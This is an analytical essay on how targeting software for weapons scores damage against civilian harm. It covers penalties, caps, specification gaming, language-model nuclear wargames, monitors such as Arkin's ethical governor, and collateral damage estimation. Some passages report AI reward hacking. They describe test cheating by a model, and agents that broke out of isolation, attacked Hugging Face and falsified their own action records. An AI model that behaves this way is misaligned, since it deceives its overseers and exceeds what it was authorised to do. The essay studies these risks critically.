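The other remedy is to penalise expected deaths. The staff choose a weight, and the software subtracts that many points for each expected death. Attacking A and C now scores 18.8 minus 6 times the weight, while attacking A and B still scores 12. The two scores are equal at a weight of 6.8 ÷ 6, or about 1.13, so the software still picks C only if the weight is below that.

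The table compares the plans that split the weapons, using a weight of 2. Sending both weapons to one target scores at most 11.9, even without a penalty.

| Plan | Damage only | Weight of 2, with 6 deaths expected at C | Weight of 2, with 2 deaths expected at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 18.8 | 6.8 | 14.8 |
| B and C | 14.8 | 2.8 | 10.8 |
| A and B | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

With the correct estimate of 6 deaths, the software does not attack C. If the estimate is wrongly set at 2, the software attacks C, and an average of 6 people die.

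### Penalties, bans and the estimates behind them

A penalty for civilian deaths sets how much damage counts as equal to one death. At a weight of 2, the certain destruction of target A offsets five civilian deaths. Officers might well approve a settings page that shows a weight of 2, though few would sign a written statement of that trade-off.

The rate also depends on the scale of the target values. Suppose an analyst doubles all three values, perhaps to match another unit's lists, and leaves the weight at 2. If the software scored damage alone, the ranking of plans would stay the same, because every score would double. With the penalty, A and C now score 37.6 minus 12, or 25.6, against 24 for A and B, so the software attacks C again. A civilian life now counts for half as much relative to the targets, even though the analyst didn't change the weight. Raising only C's value, from 12 to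 18, also makes the software attack C.

A ban on C doesn't have this weakness, because the software can't choose C however many points it is worth. But a cap ignores any harm below its limit. If the cap is 2 expected deaths and there is no penalty, the software will choose a plan expected to kill two people over one expected to kill nobody if the first scores even a tenth of a point more. Designers can combine a cap with a penalty, so that the worst plans are banned and any remaining harm lowers a plan's score.

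*Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) describes a future planning AI for the US Army. Staff could raise the weight of an objective, penalise actions that endanger personnel or equipment, or set constraints that prohibit some actions altogether. The paper does not report on a working system. It lists ethical implications and civilians' actions among the things the software should analyse, but its example of a penalty protects the army's own personnel and equipment.

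Another approach is to score damage and harm separately. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) adds the cost of the weapons as a second objective, which produces a set of plans in which the defenders can't improve on one objective without losing on the other. The same method would work with civilian deaths. In the example it would leave two plans, A and C with 18.8 points and 6 deaths, and A and B with 12 points and no deaths. A commander would then see the trade-off before choosing. This seems better than a hidden weight, but it needs a person with time to choose, and there may be no such person or time when a weapon replans in flight.

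All of these methods depend on the estimate of harm. At a weight of 2, the software spares C only if its estimate exceeds 3.4 deaths. A cap of 2 fails under the same error as the penalty, because a plan with an estimate of 2 deaths is still allowed. Even a correct average can mislead. If there is a one-in-three chance that 6 people are in the building and otherwise it is empty, the expected number of deaths is 2, but a strike would kill either 6 people or nobody.

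Optimising makes wrong estimates more dangerous. Suppose a system with a weight of 2 faces the choice in the example 100 times. In 90 cases it correctly estimates 6 deaths and spares C. In the other 10 it wrongly estimates 2 deaths and attacks C. Every attack on C therefore rests on a wrong estimate, even though only a tenth of all the estimates are wrong. A tester who checked a random sample of estimates would report about 90% accuracy and miss that the errors caused all the attacks on C.

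Underestimates are also likely, because sensors used to find launchers collect little about people indoors. Software that used the outdated entry for the Minab school without checking it would count no children there, so even the strictest cap might allow the strike.

The damage side has similar problems, because the standard formula assumes that each target has been identified correctly. Suppose C is worth 12 if it is a launcher and nothing otherwise. If the probability that it is a launcher is 32%, one weapon adds about 3.5 points at C, so B is the better choice even without counting civilians. If the system has counted one sensor's alert twice and reports 81%, C appears to add 8.7 points and goes back into the plan.

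### Why the law supplies no exchange rate

A designer can't look up the correct weight in a treaty, because the rule of proportionality doesn't specify how many civilian deaths destroying a launcher can justify, or provide a unit for measuring military advantage. Armies sometimes adopt their own numbers, as the Israeli military reportedly did in Gaza, but those numbers don't settle whether a particular attack is lawful.

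Engineers cannot simply supply the missing figure, because the advantage of destroying a launcher depends on the situation that day. It may be large while the launcher is about to fire on a city, and small a week later when the enemy is retreating. A weight that an officer fixed before launch would be the same in both cases.

Some legal rules don't allow trade-offs. If C is a school with no military use, the principle of distinction forbids attacking it, whatever the score. If a designer only gives schools a high penalty, a large enough target value entered by mistake will still outweigh it. A ban on attacking schools represents the rule much better, provided that the system correctly identifies them.

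A calculation helps more with the duty to spare civilians when several targets offer a similar military advantage. Software can list alternatives that a tired planner would overlook, and show how many lives each would take and how much military advantage it would give up. There is a reasonable case for using numbers here, since officers who decide by instinct also trade lives against advantage, at a rate nobody can inspect. But a person still has to judge whether the advantages are really similar, because a formula that scores only damage can't settle that.

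### Damage and military effect

Commanders rarely want destruction for its own sake. The Joint Chiefs of Staff open the first chapter of their targeting doctrine by quoting the Greek historian Polybius, who wrote that the object of war is to make the people who provoked it change their ways, not to annihilate them. The doctrine defines the purpose of targeting as creating specific effects that serve the commander's objectives, and an effect can be a change in behaviour as well as physical damage.

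Allied doctrines are similar. According to the Australian Defence Force's *ADDP 3.14 Targeting* (2022), the effects that attackers want can be lethal or non-lethal. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) includes psychological effects in its definition of a target. The United States formally objected that this was too broad, and kept its own definition of a target as something that performs a function for the enemy. Even under the narrower US definition, a target matters because of its function, which attackers can sometimes stop without destroying anything.

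V doesn't have to mean damage. Planners could instead enter how much they expect destroying each target to help the campaign, and could subtract points for destroying a bridge that their own troops need. The harder problem is that the formula adds up the values of individual targets, while effects often depend on combinations. If an enemy can use either of two bridges, destroying one achieves little and destroying both may stop an advance. If each bridge is worth 10 points, destroying one still scores 10, and the next weapon may then go to a different target. Planners can treat the pair as a single target, but only if they have noticed the connection.

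Effects can also reach far beyond the target. The Australian doctrine warns that a tactical action can have a disproportionate strategic effect, so it calls for the chief of the defence force to have visibility and control of targeting. A government may lose an ally over a strike that kills a wedding party, and a score that counts vehicles would not include that loss.

Designers are still likely to measure success by damage, because people can count wrecked vehicles the same afternoon, while it may take weeks to learn whether the enemy has changed its plans. But a system judged by damage can score well without helping the commander. This is one way specification gaming arises, where a system meets its stated objective in a way its designers did not intend.

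### Firing now or waiting

The basic formula assumes that the attackers or defenders use all their weapons at once. In a longer fight, they must also decide how many to hold back. Kline describes two versions of this problem. In one, called shoot-look-shoot, they fire, check which targets survived and fire again. In the other, a second wave arrives later, and the defenders know only the probability of each possible number of missiles in it.

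Looking before firing again can save weapons. In the example with C off limits, firing at A and B together gives an expected score of 12. If the attackers instead fire one weapon at A and check the result, they can fire the second at B if A is destroyed, or at A again if it isn't. This raises the expected score to 12.8.

This works only if the look is accurate. If smoke hides the wreck and the software always reports a miss, both weapons go to A and the expected score falls to 9.6, which is worse than not looking. By the time the second weapon arrives, people may also have gathered around the wreck, such as neighbours trying to pull someone out. An estimate of civilian harm made before the first strike would not include them.

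Deciding whether to wait for a better target also requires an estimate of the chance that one will appear. Suppose a drone has one weapon, and A is about to drive out of reach. Firing now scores 8. A target as valuable as C, but with no civilians nearby, may appear later and would score 10.8. Waiting is worth it only if the chance of this is above 74%, and somebody has to estimate that chance in advance. If the estimate is too high, the drone may end its flight with the weapon unused. A designer who counts an unused weapon as a failure gives the software a reason to attack something less valuable before the fuel runs out, even when the commander would rather have the drone back.

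A limit on harm must also specify the period it covers, such as one attack or a whole mission. A cap of 2 expected deaths per attack allows 20 over ten attacks, and a system that replans can divide one large attack into ten small ones. A cap on the whole mission prevents this, but each weapon in the group then needs current data on how much of the cap the others have used. If jamming cuts the group in two, each half may use all of the remainder, and together they would exceed the cap.

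## What goes wrong when damage is the only goal

A cap on expected deaths covers only the deaths included in the estimate. In the two-weapon example, a score that left out civilians gave six deaths no weight. A damage score also leaves out deaths that come months later, the limits of what people authorised and the reason they are fighting.

### Harm that arrives after the strike

A missile that destroys an electrical substation at night may kill nobody. But if the substation powers a city's water pumps and hospitals, people will soon be drinking from the river, and the hospitals will depend on generators until the fuel runs out. Humanitarian organisations call these reverberating effects. Drone footage of the burning substation won't show a child who falls ill six weeks later, so the people or software that set the value of the next substation won't account for the illness.

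During the 1991 Gulf War, coalition bombing cut off most of Iraq's electricity, and water treatment and sewage pumping failed as a result. Beth Daponte, an American demographer, later estimated that the war killed about 3,500 civilians directly and about 111,000 people through its later effects on health. The larger figure is much less certain and also reflects sanctions and the uprisings that followed the war, so nobody knows how many of those deaths were caused by bombing the grid. If it caused a tenth of them, that would still be about three times the number of direct civilian deaths.

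A penalty meant to protect civilians can lead to more deaths if it counts only the immediate ones. Suppose a strike on a barracks is worth 10 points and would kill 2 civilians next door. A strike on a substation is worth 8 points and would kill nobody immediately, but 120 people would die from unsafe water over the following six months. Software that scores damage alone picks the barracks. A penalty of 2 points for each immediate death lowers the barracks to 6 points, so the software picks the substation and 120 people die instead of 2.

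They could try to include the later deaths, but these depend on things like the season, the number of spare transformers in the country and whether repair crews can reach the site. A planning staff with a week might produce a rough estimate, but a weapon that replans in flight has only seconds.

Reinforcement learning can give later harm even less weight, because it usually discounts later rewards and penalties. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, a death 60 days after the strike counts for about 0.2% as much as a death on the day itself. The simulated mission probably ends soon after impact, in which case the later death isn't counted at all.

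A weapon that fails to explode adds nothing to a damage score, even though it can still kill people years later. American aircraft dropped about 270 million bomblets on Laos between 1964 and 1973, and up to 80 million of them did not explode. Unexploded munitions have killed or injured more than 20,000 people there since the war.

### When the measure replaces the aim

Specification gaming occurs when a system meets its stated objective in an unintended way. In a well-known case from 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing video game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players did on average.

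Goodhart's law is the broader idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to control things by it. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975 while writing about monetary policy. The usual wording, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

Suppose a commander wants launchers destroyed, and the planning software gets a point whenever drone video shows a burning vehicle. A missile has a 0.5 chance of setting fire to an armoured launcher and a 0.9 chance of setting fire to a plywood decoy. On average, ten missiles fired at launchers will destroy 5 launchers and earn 5 points, while ten fired at decoys will destroy no launchers and earn 9 points. If the software learns from its scores, it will increasingly target decoys, which gives the enemy a reason to build more. This can happen without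 the program representing deceit in any way. The number of burning vehicles may have been quite a good guide to the number of destroyed launchers before the software began optimising for it.

People respond to measures in the same way. In Vietnam there was no front line to push forward, so US commanders measured progress largely by the number of enemy dead, and officers' careers came to depend on the count. In Operation Speedy Express, in the Mekong Delta in 1968 and 1969, the US Army's 9th Infantry Division reported nearly 11,000 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons. An internal Army report later put civilian casualties at 5,000 to 7,000. When Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed the Army generals who had commanded in Vietnam, only 2% considered the body count a valid measure of progress.

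General William Westmoreland, who commanded US forces in Vietnam, defended the body count. He argued that a war without fronts left him little else to measure, and that the figures missed men whose comrades carried them away or who died later of their wounds. In 1995 Vietnam's government said that 1.1 million communist fighters had died. That is of the same order as the American total, but it covers more years and doesn't show whether any particular division counted farmers as soldiers. North Vietnam also replaced its losses and kept fighting, so even an accurate count would have been little help to Washington in judging who was winning.

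Ukraine runs a more careful scheme. Drone units upload video of their strikes, officials check it and award points, and the units exchange the points for drones and other equipment in an online shop. In 2025 a destroyed tank earned 40 points, and officials raised the reward for killing a soldier from 6 points to 12. They gave far more for capturing one alive. Some soldiers complained to reporters that crews wasted drones on vehicles already out of action, or quarrelled over who had made a kill.

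Mykhailo Fedorov, who ran the scheme as digital minister, replied that it sends scarce drones to the units that use them best and gives the government verified data on what works. Officials can also change the value assigned to each target. They raised the value of infantry when Russian troops began to attack on foot in small groups. This is a good defence, and better than Westmoreland's, because officials expect the measure to become outdated and somebody has the job of revising it. It holds only while officials revise the values faster than crews learn to exploit them. A weapon that carries a table of target values gets no such correction between launch and impact.

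### Going beyond what people authorised

The most famous story about a weapon exceeding its instructions is not true. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. Its operator sometimes refused permission to strike, which kept it from earning points, so it killed the operator. When its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the tower that relayed the operator's orders. Newspapers around the world repeated the story. Within days Hamilton said he had misspoken, he had been describing a thought experiment, and the Air Force had never run such a simulation.

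Real evidence comes from AI models that write software. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on programming tasks. METR counts a model as cheating if it raises its score by exploiting a fault in the test or using a method the task forbids. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that set out the expected answer.

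The cheating also made the measurement unreliable. METR wanted to find how long a task the model can complete half the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. The estimate is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, more than 270 if it counts as success, and 71 (with an error range of 13 to 11,400) if those attempts are left out. METR considers none of these figures robust. It also warns that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, and notes that OpenAI had to approve the report before publication.

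Weapons testers could face the same difficulty. If software scores hits on a test range by exploiting a quirk of the range, such as targets that always stand on the same concrete pads, its hit rate will be a poor guide to its performance in a war. The testers would have to notice the quirk before they could decide how to count those hits.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a more serious case. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of many AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those went on to attack the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents usually started looking for a way to cheat after receiving a task that a fault in the test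 had made impossible. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored.

The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack lay outside their assigned tasks, but they joined in anyway. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, because they expected the scoring system to check how they had obtained their answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check. About 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained falsified entries, all on a small scale. The exact numbers may change, because the investigators relied heavily on AI tools they describe as often unreliable and were missing a small part of the agents' communication. The main finding, that hundreds of agents left their authorised task in pursuit of a score, does not depend on those numbers.

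This is strong evidence about capable language-model agents but much weaker evidence about weapons. The agents could write and run programs, work for days and learn from each other's failures, while a glide bomb can do none of that. Headquarters planning software that writes its own code and sends instructions across a network would be a closer match, especially if its makers judged it by the number of targets it produced.

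The impossible tasks may be more directly relevant to weapons. A drone sent to destroy a launcher in an area with none has no legitimate way to succeed either. It wouldn't hack anything, but if its score penalises an unused warhead, it might attack whatever looks most like a launcher, such as a crane lorry.

### How local damage can prolong or widen a war

A strike can destroy its intended target and still prolong the war, because a surrender requires someone who can order it and troops who receive the order and obey. A table that gave points for leaders and command posts would have ranked the Imperial Palace in Tokyo near the top, but in 1945 American bomber crews had instructions to avoid it. That August Emperor Hirohito announced Japan's surrender by radio, and Japanese forces across Asia laid down their arms, mostly without further fighting.

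Destruction can also bring the enemy new supporters. During the Vietnam War, US military computers turned the answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a single security grade, which planners used to direct air strikes. The economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin realised that some hamlets with almost identical scores had received different grades only because of rounding, and that those with the worse grade were bombed more. Comparing these hamlets comes close to a random experiment. In a 2018 article, they reported that bombing increased the communist insurgents' military and political activity and weakened local government. This is unusually good evidence that causing more damage can set back the side that causes it. But it comes from one war and from bombing far less precise than today's, so it doesn't prove that every strike recruits enemies.

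Attacking some targets can bring other countries or other kinds of weapons into a war. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones attacked Russian radar sites that warn of incoming nuclear missiles. Ukraine had a plausible military reason, since the radars might also track Ukrainian weapons, but American officials worried that Russia would see a threat to its nuclear forces. If a table of target values has only one entry for "radar", a radar that warns of nuclear attack gets the same value as one that guides air-defence missiles.

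### What wargames with language models have found

Nobody can test AI advice in a real nuclear crisis, so researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary states. These experiments are relevant to the advice staffs already get from language models, not to the software inside munitions. As Kenneth Payne of King's College London said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but the models already shape the discussions of human strategists.

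*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first such studies, and the five models it tested are now long out of date. In each simulation, one model played all eight countries for 14 turns and chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers scored each action by severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. GPT-3.5 escalated most. Its average score rose from about 10 to 26 in a scenario that began with no conflict. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while a version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7% of its actions. Rivera and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and warn that the prompts' wording probably affected the results.

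Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead rival nuclear powers against each other in 21 games. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when losing badly. Threats mostly failed too, with opponents backing down after only 25% of nuclear-level moves.

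GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. It lost all four of its games without a time limit, usually because it showed restraint while its opponent advanced. It escalated much further in its eight games with a deadline and won six of them. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario. Still, a tester who had seen only the games without a deadline would have judged GPT-5.2 safe.

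With a small probability, Payne's game replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and the opponent never learned that it was an accident. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars began this way. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 accidents and objects that Payne's totals for each model include them. This is a fair objection to the totals, but the accidents were only about 7% of all moves and can't explain why the models never conceded anything.

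The 95% figure has also caused confusion. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to threats, but the paper gives 95% both for games in which the two sides threatened each other and for games with tactical nuclear use.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) comes closest to testing what happens when an objective leaves people out. The prompt tells a model that its country's leaders expect it to win, and mentions neither civilians nor ethics. Only the model's side has nuclear weapons, so launching them guarantees victory at no risk. In one version, the model's side is already certain to win without them. Four of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, still launched in all 30 of their English-language runs. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of its English-language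 runs, but never when given the same prompt in Japanese.

Sonnet's written reasoning in English helps to explain the split. When it raised moral considerations unprompted, it launched in 1 of 13 runs, compared with 11 of 17 otherwise. Touchent drew up the list of moral words after reading the answers, and the link may not be causal. The prompt also presented the decision as a move in an academic game in which launching was the right answer, so the high launch rates are better evidence that models follow a narrow objective than that they favor nuclear war. Some models considered part of what the objective omitted, but whether they did so could depend on the language of the prompt. A program that solves the weapon-target formula has no such background knowledge and will consider only what the formula includes.

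The largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found less aggressive behaviour. It tested eight models on variations of 151 scenarios written by specialists and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time and threatening to use them between 8% and 22% of the time.

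Part of the gap between 2% and Payne's 95% arises because the first is a share of choices and the second is a share of games. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices each, counting both sides. If a model used nuclear weapons in 2% of its choices, and each choice were independent, 47% of such games would include at least one use. The rest of the gap probably arises because pressure can build up over a game's many turns, while Jensen and colleagues asked single multiple-choice questions.

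For anyone who takes advice from these models, the study's most useful finding is that they often give different answers to the same question. Each model answered each question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of the escalation questions, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks once sees one confident recommendation and can't tell that another run might have contradicted it. The study has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether a group of officers would agree more often.

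Other researchers doubt that such games reveal much about war. Panda and Reddie (2026) responded to Payne's study in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. According to the blogger stzifkas's summary in *The Models Learned Escalation From Us* (2026), they argue that wargames are valuable for revealing how people think under pressure, and that a model's behaviour in a simulated crisis is not the same thing. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report on a wargame about NATO's defence of the Arctic, found that an AI adversary could behave too rationally and underrepresent leaders' psychology and political volatility.

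The results also depend on how each study is designed. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries. To their surprise, the AI players at first avoided war, although they staged nuclear demonstrations. Together, the studies indicate that language models can recommend extreme escalation, but nobody can yet predict when they will.

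### When opposing systems react to each other

In Payne's games, neither side could act again until both had chosen a move, but real systems may act without waiting for anyone. Two automated systems can escalate together even if each follows a rule that its owners consider moderate.

Suppose country A's system answers every attack with 1.5 times as many drones as it has just faced, while country B's answers with 0.6 times as many. Each full round multiplies the number of drones by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, so the exchange dies out. If B raises its figure to 0.8, it still answers with fewer drones than it faces, which hardly looks aggressive, but each round now multiplies the number by 1.2. An exchange that starts with 10 drones reaches about 62 after ten rounds and 383 after twenty, which takes ten minutes if each round lasts 30 seconds. Neither government could predict this growth, because each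 knows only its own rule.

Something similar happened in 2011, when two booksellers on Amazon used programs that set their prices based on each other's. One charged slightly less than its rival and the other about 1.27 times as much, so the price of a textbook on the biology of flies rose to more than $23 million before anyone noticed. Nobody lost money, and a person could fix the price the next day, but people can't call back a drone attack in the same way.

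The arithmetic leaves out the limits on how many drones a country has and how quickly it can launch them. No public record describes two autonomous weapon systems escalating a fight by themselves. A fast automatic response can also be purely defensive. When a ship's gun shoots down an incoming missile, there is no time for a person to approve the shot, but destroying the missile gives the other side little new reason to attack. The danger is greater when the automatic response is a strike on the other side's launchers or troops, and greatest when that strike responds to a false alarm.

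Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, argue that competition will push armies in this direction anyway. If AI assistance works, each side will want more of it, and people will move from making decisions to supervising them and finally to being a "killswitch operator". They think fully automated, always-on systems are inevitable unless a treaty prevents them. This is an argument, not a finding, and it rests partly on an analogy with hand-to-hand fighting, in which a fighter who stops to think gets hit. Seven years later, makers of Western and Ukrainian drone swarms still say that people authorise the strikes, so the outcome doesn't look inevitable yet. But the pressure Feldman and colleagues describe is real, because keeping a person in the loop usually makes a side slower.

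A person with a switch also needs time to use it. In the drone example, an officer who takes two minutes to learn of the exchange, two to understand it and one to reach a superior will miss ten rounds, during which the number of drones will grow sixfold.

### How much room a munition has to game its goal

How relevant cases of software cheating are to a weapon depends on how far the weapon adapts. There is good reason to doubt their relevance to a munition, which can steer, perhaps pick from a short list of options, and explode, but can't rewrite its own score.

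A missile with a fixed target can't game its score, because it chooses nothing. Any gaming happens earlier, when people or software draw up the target list. A headquarters that has to report a certain number of strikes a day can fill its list with easy targets. The missile can still do all the harm that the score omits. If its target is the substation that powers a city's water supply, the city loses its water.

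A weapon that chooses among approved plays has almost as little room to game its goal, because engineers can check every play. The weak point is the condition that starts each play. A bomb that may move on to its second target once the first is destroyed needs a test for destruction, and a smoke generator beside the first target might be enough to trigger the switch. That would be error or enemy deception rather than gaming, though the difference may not matter to the attackers.

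Replanning gives the software more choices. Even six bombs can be assigned in thousands of ways, but the software can only send bombs to targets and can't invent a new kind of action. It can, however, find every mistake in the table of values. If somebody has set the value of one type of vehicle too high, the search will repeatedly send weapons to vehicles of that type, and an enemy who notices can draw weapons away by parking a few such vehicles where they pose no threat.

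The objection is much weaker for a learned policy, because a few actions can produce an enormous number of behaviours. A drone that can only turn left, turn right or fly straight, and that chooses ten times a second, has 3¹⁰⁰ possible paths over ten seconds, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Training searches those paths for ones that score well in the simulator, including ones that exploit its flaws. If the simulator counts any explosion within ten metres of a target as a kill, even with a wall in between, the policy may learn to attack through walls. The simulator in the AlphaDogfight Trials counted the winner's risky head-on shots like any others. The drone doesn't have to discover anything in flight, because it uses what the policy learned in training.

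A weapon that learned in use would keep changing its strategy to raise its damage score during the war, when that score is least reliable. It would have to learn from reported damage, which is easiest to report after daylight strikes on things that burn. Even with only two actions to choose from, it could increasingly attack such targets whether or not they mattered. No known weapon learns this way, so this remains a prediction.

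## Limits built into the weapon and into its use

A weapon with a badly chosen goal may still do little harm if it can attack only a few kinds of object, in a small area, for a short time. People set these limits before launch. During flight, software may block an attack, or a person may have to approve it. If neither stops a bad attack, someone may still be able to call it off.

### Target types, area, time and number

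Suppose a weapon mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a launcher, and circles for eight hours over an area where it sees 500 new civilian vehicles an hour. It will see 4,000 of them and, on average, mistake four for launchers. If its users halve both the area and the time, it will see about 1,000 and mistake one on average. A cap of two engagements limits the weapon to attacking at most two civilian vehicles, though it does not make any single mistake less likely.

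Each of these limits can fail. A limit on area depends on the weapon's estimate of its position, so an enemy who sends false satellite signals could make the weapon search a town outside the permitted area. A limit on time works only if little changes before the time runs out, but a road that is empty at dawn may be full of refugees by noon. If a cap on attacks applies to each weapon separately, six weapons with a cap of two can make twelve attacks.

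A limit on target types works best when an object's type determines whether it is a lawful target. In August 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts these with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but returns to civilian use before the strike. The restriction would rule out attacks on the bus, but it would not help if the software mistook a crane lorry for a launcher, or if a tank's crew were climbing out to surrender.

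A list of approved plays restricts what the weapon may do with a permitted target. Engineers can test every play, but combinations are harder to test because ten plays can form 100,000 sequences of five. Suppose one play sends a bomb on to a second target if the first is already destroyed, and another has two bombs strike the same target together. Officers might approve both without realising that two bombs could now hit the second target. That target stands beside a block of flats, and the officers had judged one bomb acceptable there.

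### Arkin's ethical governor

A monitor is separate software that checks each proposed attack and can veto it. The best-known design is the "ethical governor" of Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. With funding from the US Army, he and two colleagues built a prototype for a simulated drone and named it after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It works in five steps:

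1. The drone's control software proposes an attack.
2. The governor turns sensor readings, maps and orders into statements such as "the target is inside the permitted area" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". It accepts an identification only if the certainty is above a threshold that people set before the mission.
3. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions. Some come from the laws of war and apply to every mission, and others come from the orders for that mission. A single match blocks the attack.
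4. It checks whether the orders require an attack on this kind of target. If they don't, the drone holds its fire even though nothing forbids the attack.
5. It searches for an acceptable way to carry out the attack. Starting with the most effective weapon, it examines the positions from which that weapon would destroy the target, discards any that would break a prohibition and keeps the one with the least expected harm. If that harm is still too great for the target's importance, it tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, it blocks the attack.

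The governor also reports which rule blocked an attack, so that the operator or the planning software can look for another plan.

Unlike the weapon-target formula, which seeks the most damage, the governor searches for the least harmful strike that would work. But it stops at the first weapon that passes, so it may never test a smaller one that would also have destroyed the target and spared another life.

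In one simulated test, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release position that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and allowed the attack.

The prototype used a table to avoid having software compute proportionality, which many critics say it can't do. People rated each target's military importance from 1 to 5, and the table allowed low collateral damage at 2, medium at 3 and high at 5, values the developers called hypothetical. Whoever sets the rating therefore makes most of the proportionality judgement before the drone has seen who is near the target.

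Defenders of such systems reply that software could do part of the test by estimating the harm, while people judge the military advantage in advance and decide how much harm would be excessive. This is reasonable for a short attack on a warship far out at sea, where the advantage won't change much and there may be no civilians nearby, but much less convincing for a long flight over a city.

The other main objection is that the governor depends on the same sensors as the software it checks, so it will tend to repeat that software's mistakes. Arkin's team openly assumed that machines would eventually be able to identify targets accurately. Their governor could use outside information, such as a map of hospitals, to catch some errors that a camera misses. But a map entry can be out of date, as the one for the Minab school was.

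Nobody has publicly shown that a weapon in service uses the governor. Arkin told Hyman, a technology writer, that researchers get "little or no feedback" from the Pentagon after they hand in a finished project. Arkin also told Robohub that his group had developed a version of the governor for health care.

### Collateral damage estimates and casualty cut-offs

Before a planned strike, US staff estimate the harm to civilians by a standard procedure called collateral damage estimation. *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2009) set out the policy, and a later edition (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2015) kept five basic questions at its centre. Planners ask whether they have identified the target, and whether civilians or protected buildings are within range of the weapon's effects. If so, they ask whether another weapon or method would reduce the harm.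 If harm remains likely, they estimate how many people the strike would kill or injure. Finally, they ask whether that harm would be excessive and whether a more senior commander must decide.

Much of this work is still clerical. Planners take a radius for the weapon from a reference table and check which buildings fall inside it. If they can't avoid a building, they estimate how many people are likely to be in that type of building at that time of day. A course syllabus that the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) issued in August lists casualty worksheets, tables of radii and software among the training materials.

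For years, US commanders compared the estimated casualties from a strike with a non-combatant casualty cut-off value. Adams (2017) defines this as the maximum number of possible civilian and non-combatant casualties that a given decision-maker has the authority to accept in one strike. If a commander's cut-off was 5 and the estimate was 7, the commander had to ask someone more senior. According to Defense Daily, such a request could go as high as the president.

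The cut-off therefore limits the commander's authority, though people can easily mistake it for a legal limit. A commander could approve a strike with an estimate of 3, but the strike could still be unlawful if the target was worth little. If the estimate was 7, the strike could go ahead with a superior's approval.

The cut-off values also changed during the war against the Islamic State group. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* describes a coalition strike at Hatra, in Iraq, that killed civilians although the cut-off was zero. In 2016 the US military loosened its rules to allow more civilian casualties, according to Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016). Defense Daily reported that the Pentagon removed numerical cut-offs from its doctrine in 2018, and that officials and advocates later discussed whether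 to bring them back.

An estimate can follow the procedure correctly and still leave people out. The 2009 edition acknowledges that the method doesn't account for weapons that malfunction, or for passers-by whom planners can't predict, such as people driving past. The method also misses civilians in a building that planners have misidentified, and deaths that come months later. Whom to count is also open to dispute. Adams argues that wounded fighters are not non-combatants and that the law does not protect them from incidental harm, so on that view they would not count towards the cut-off.

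The Pentagon says that its process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method with data from past strikes. Defense Daily quotes the sensible suggestion that the military should recalibrate its estimates if they are systematically too low. Recalibrating them requires reliable counts of the civilians the military has killed, which are often missing.

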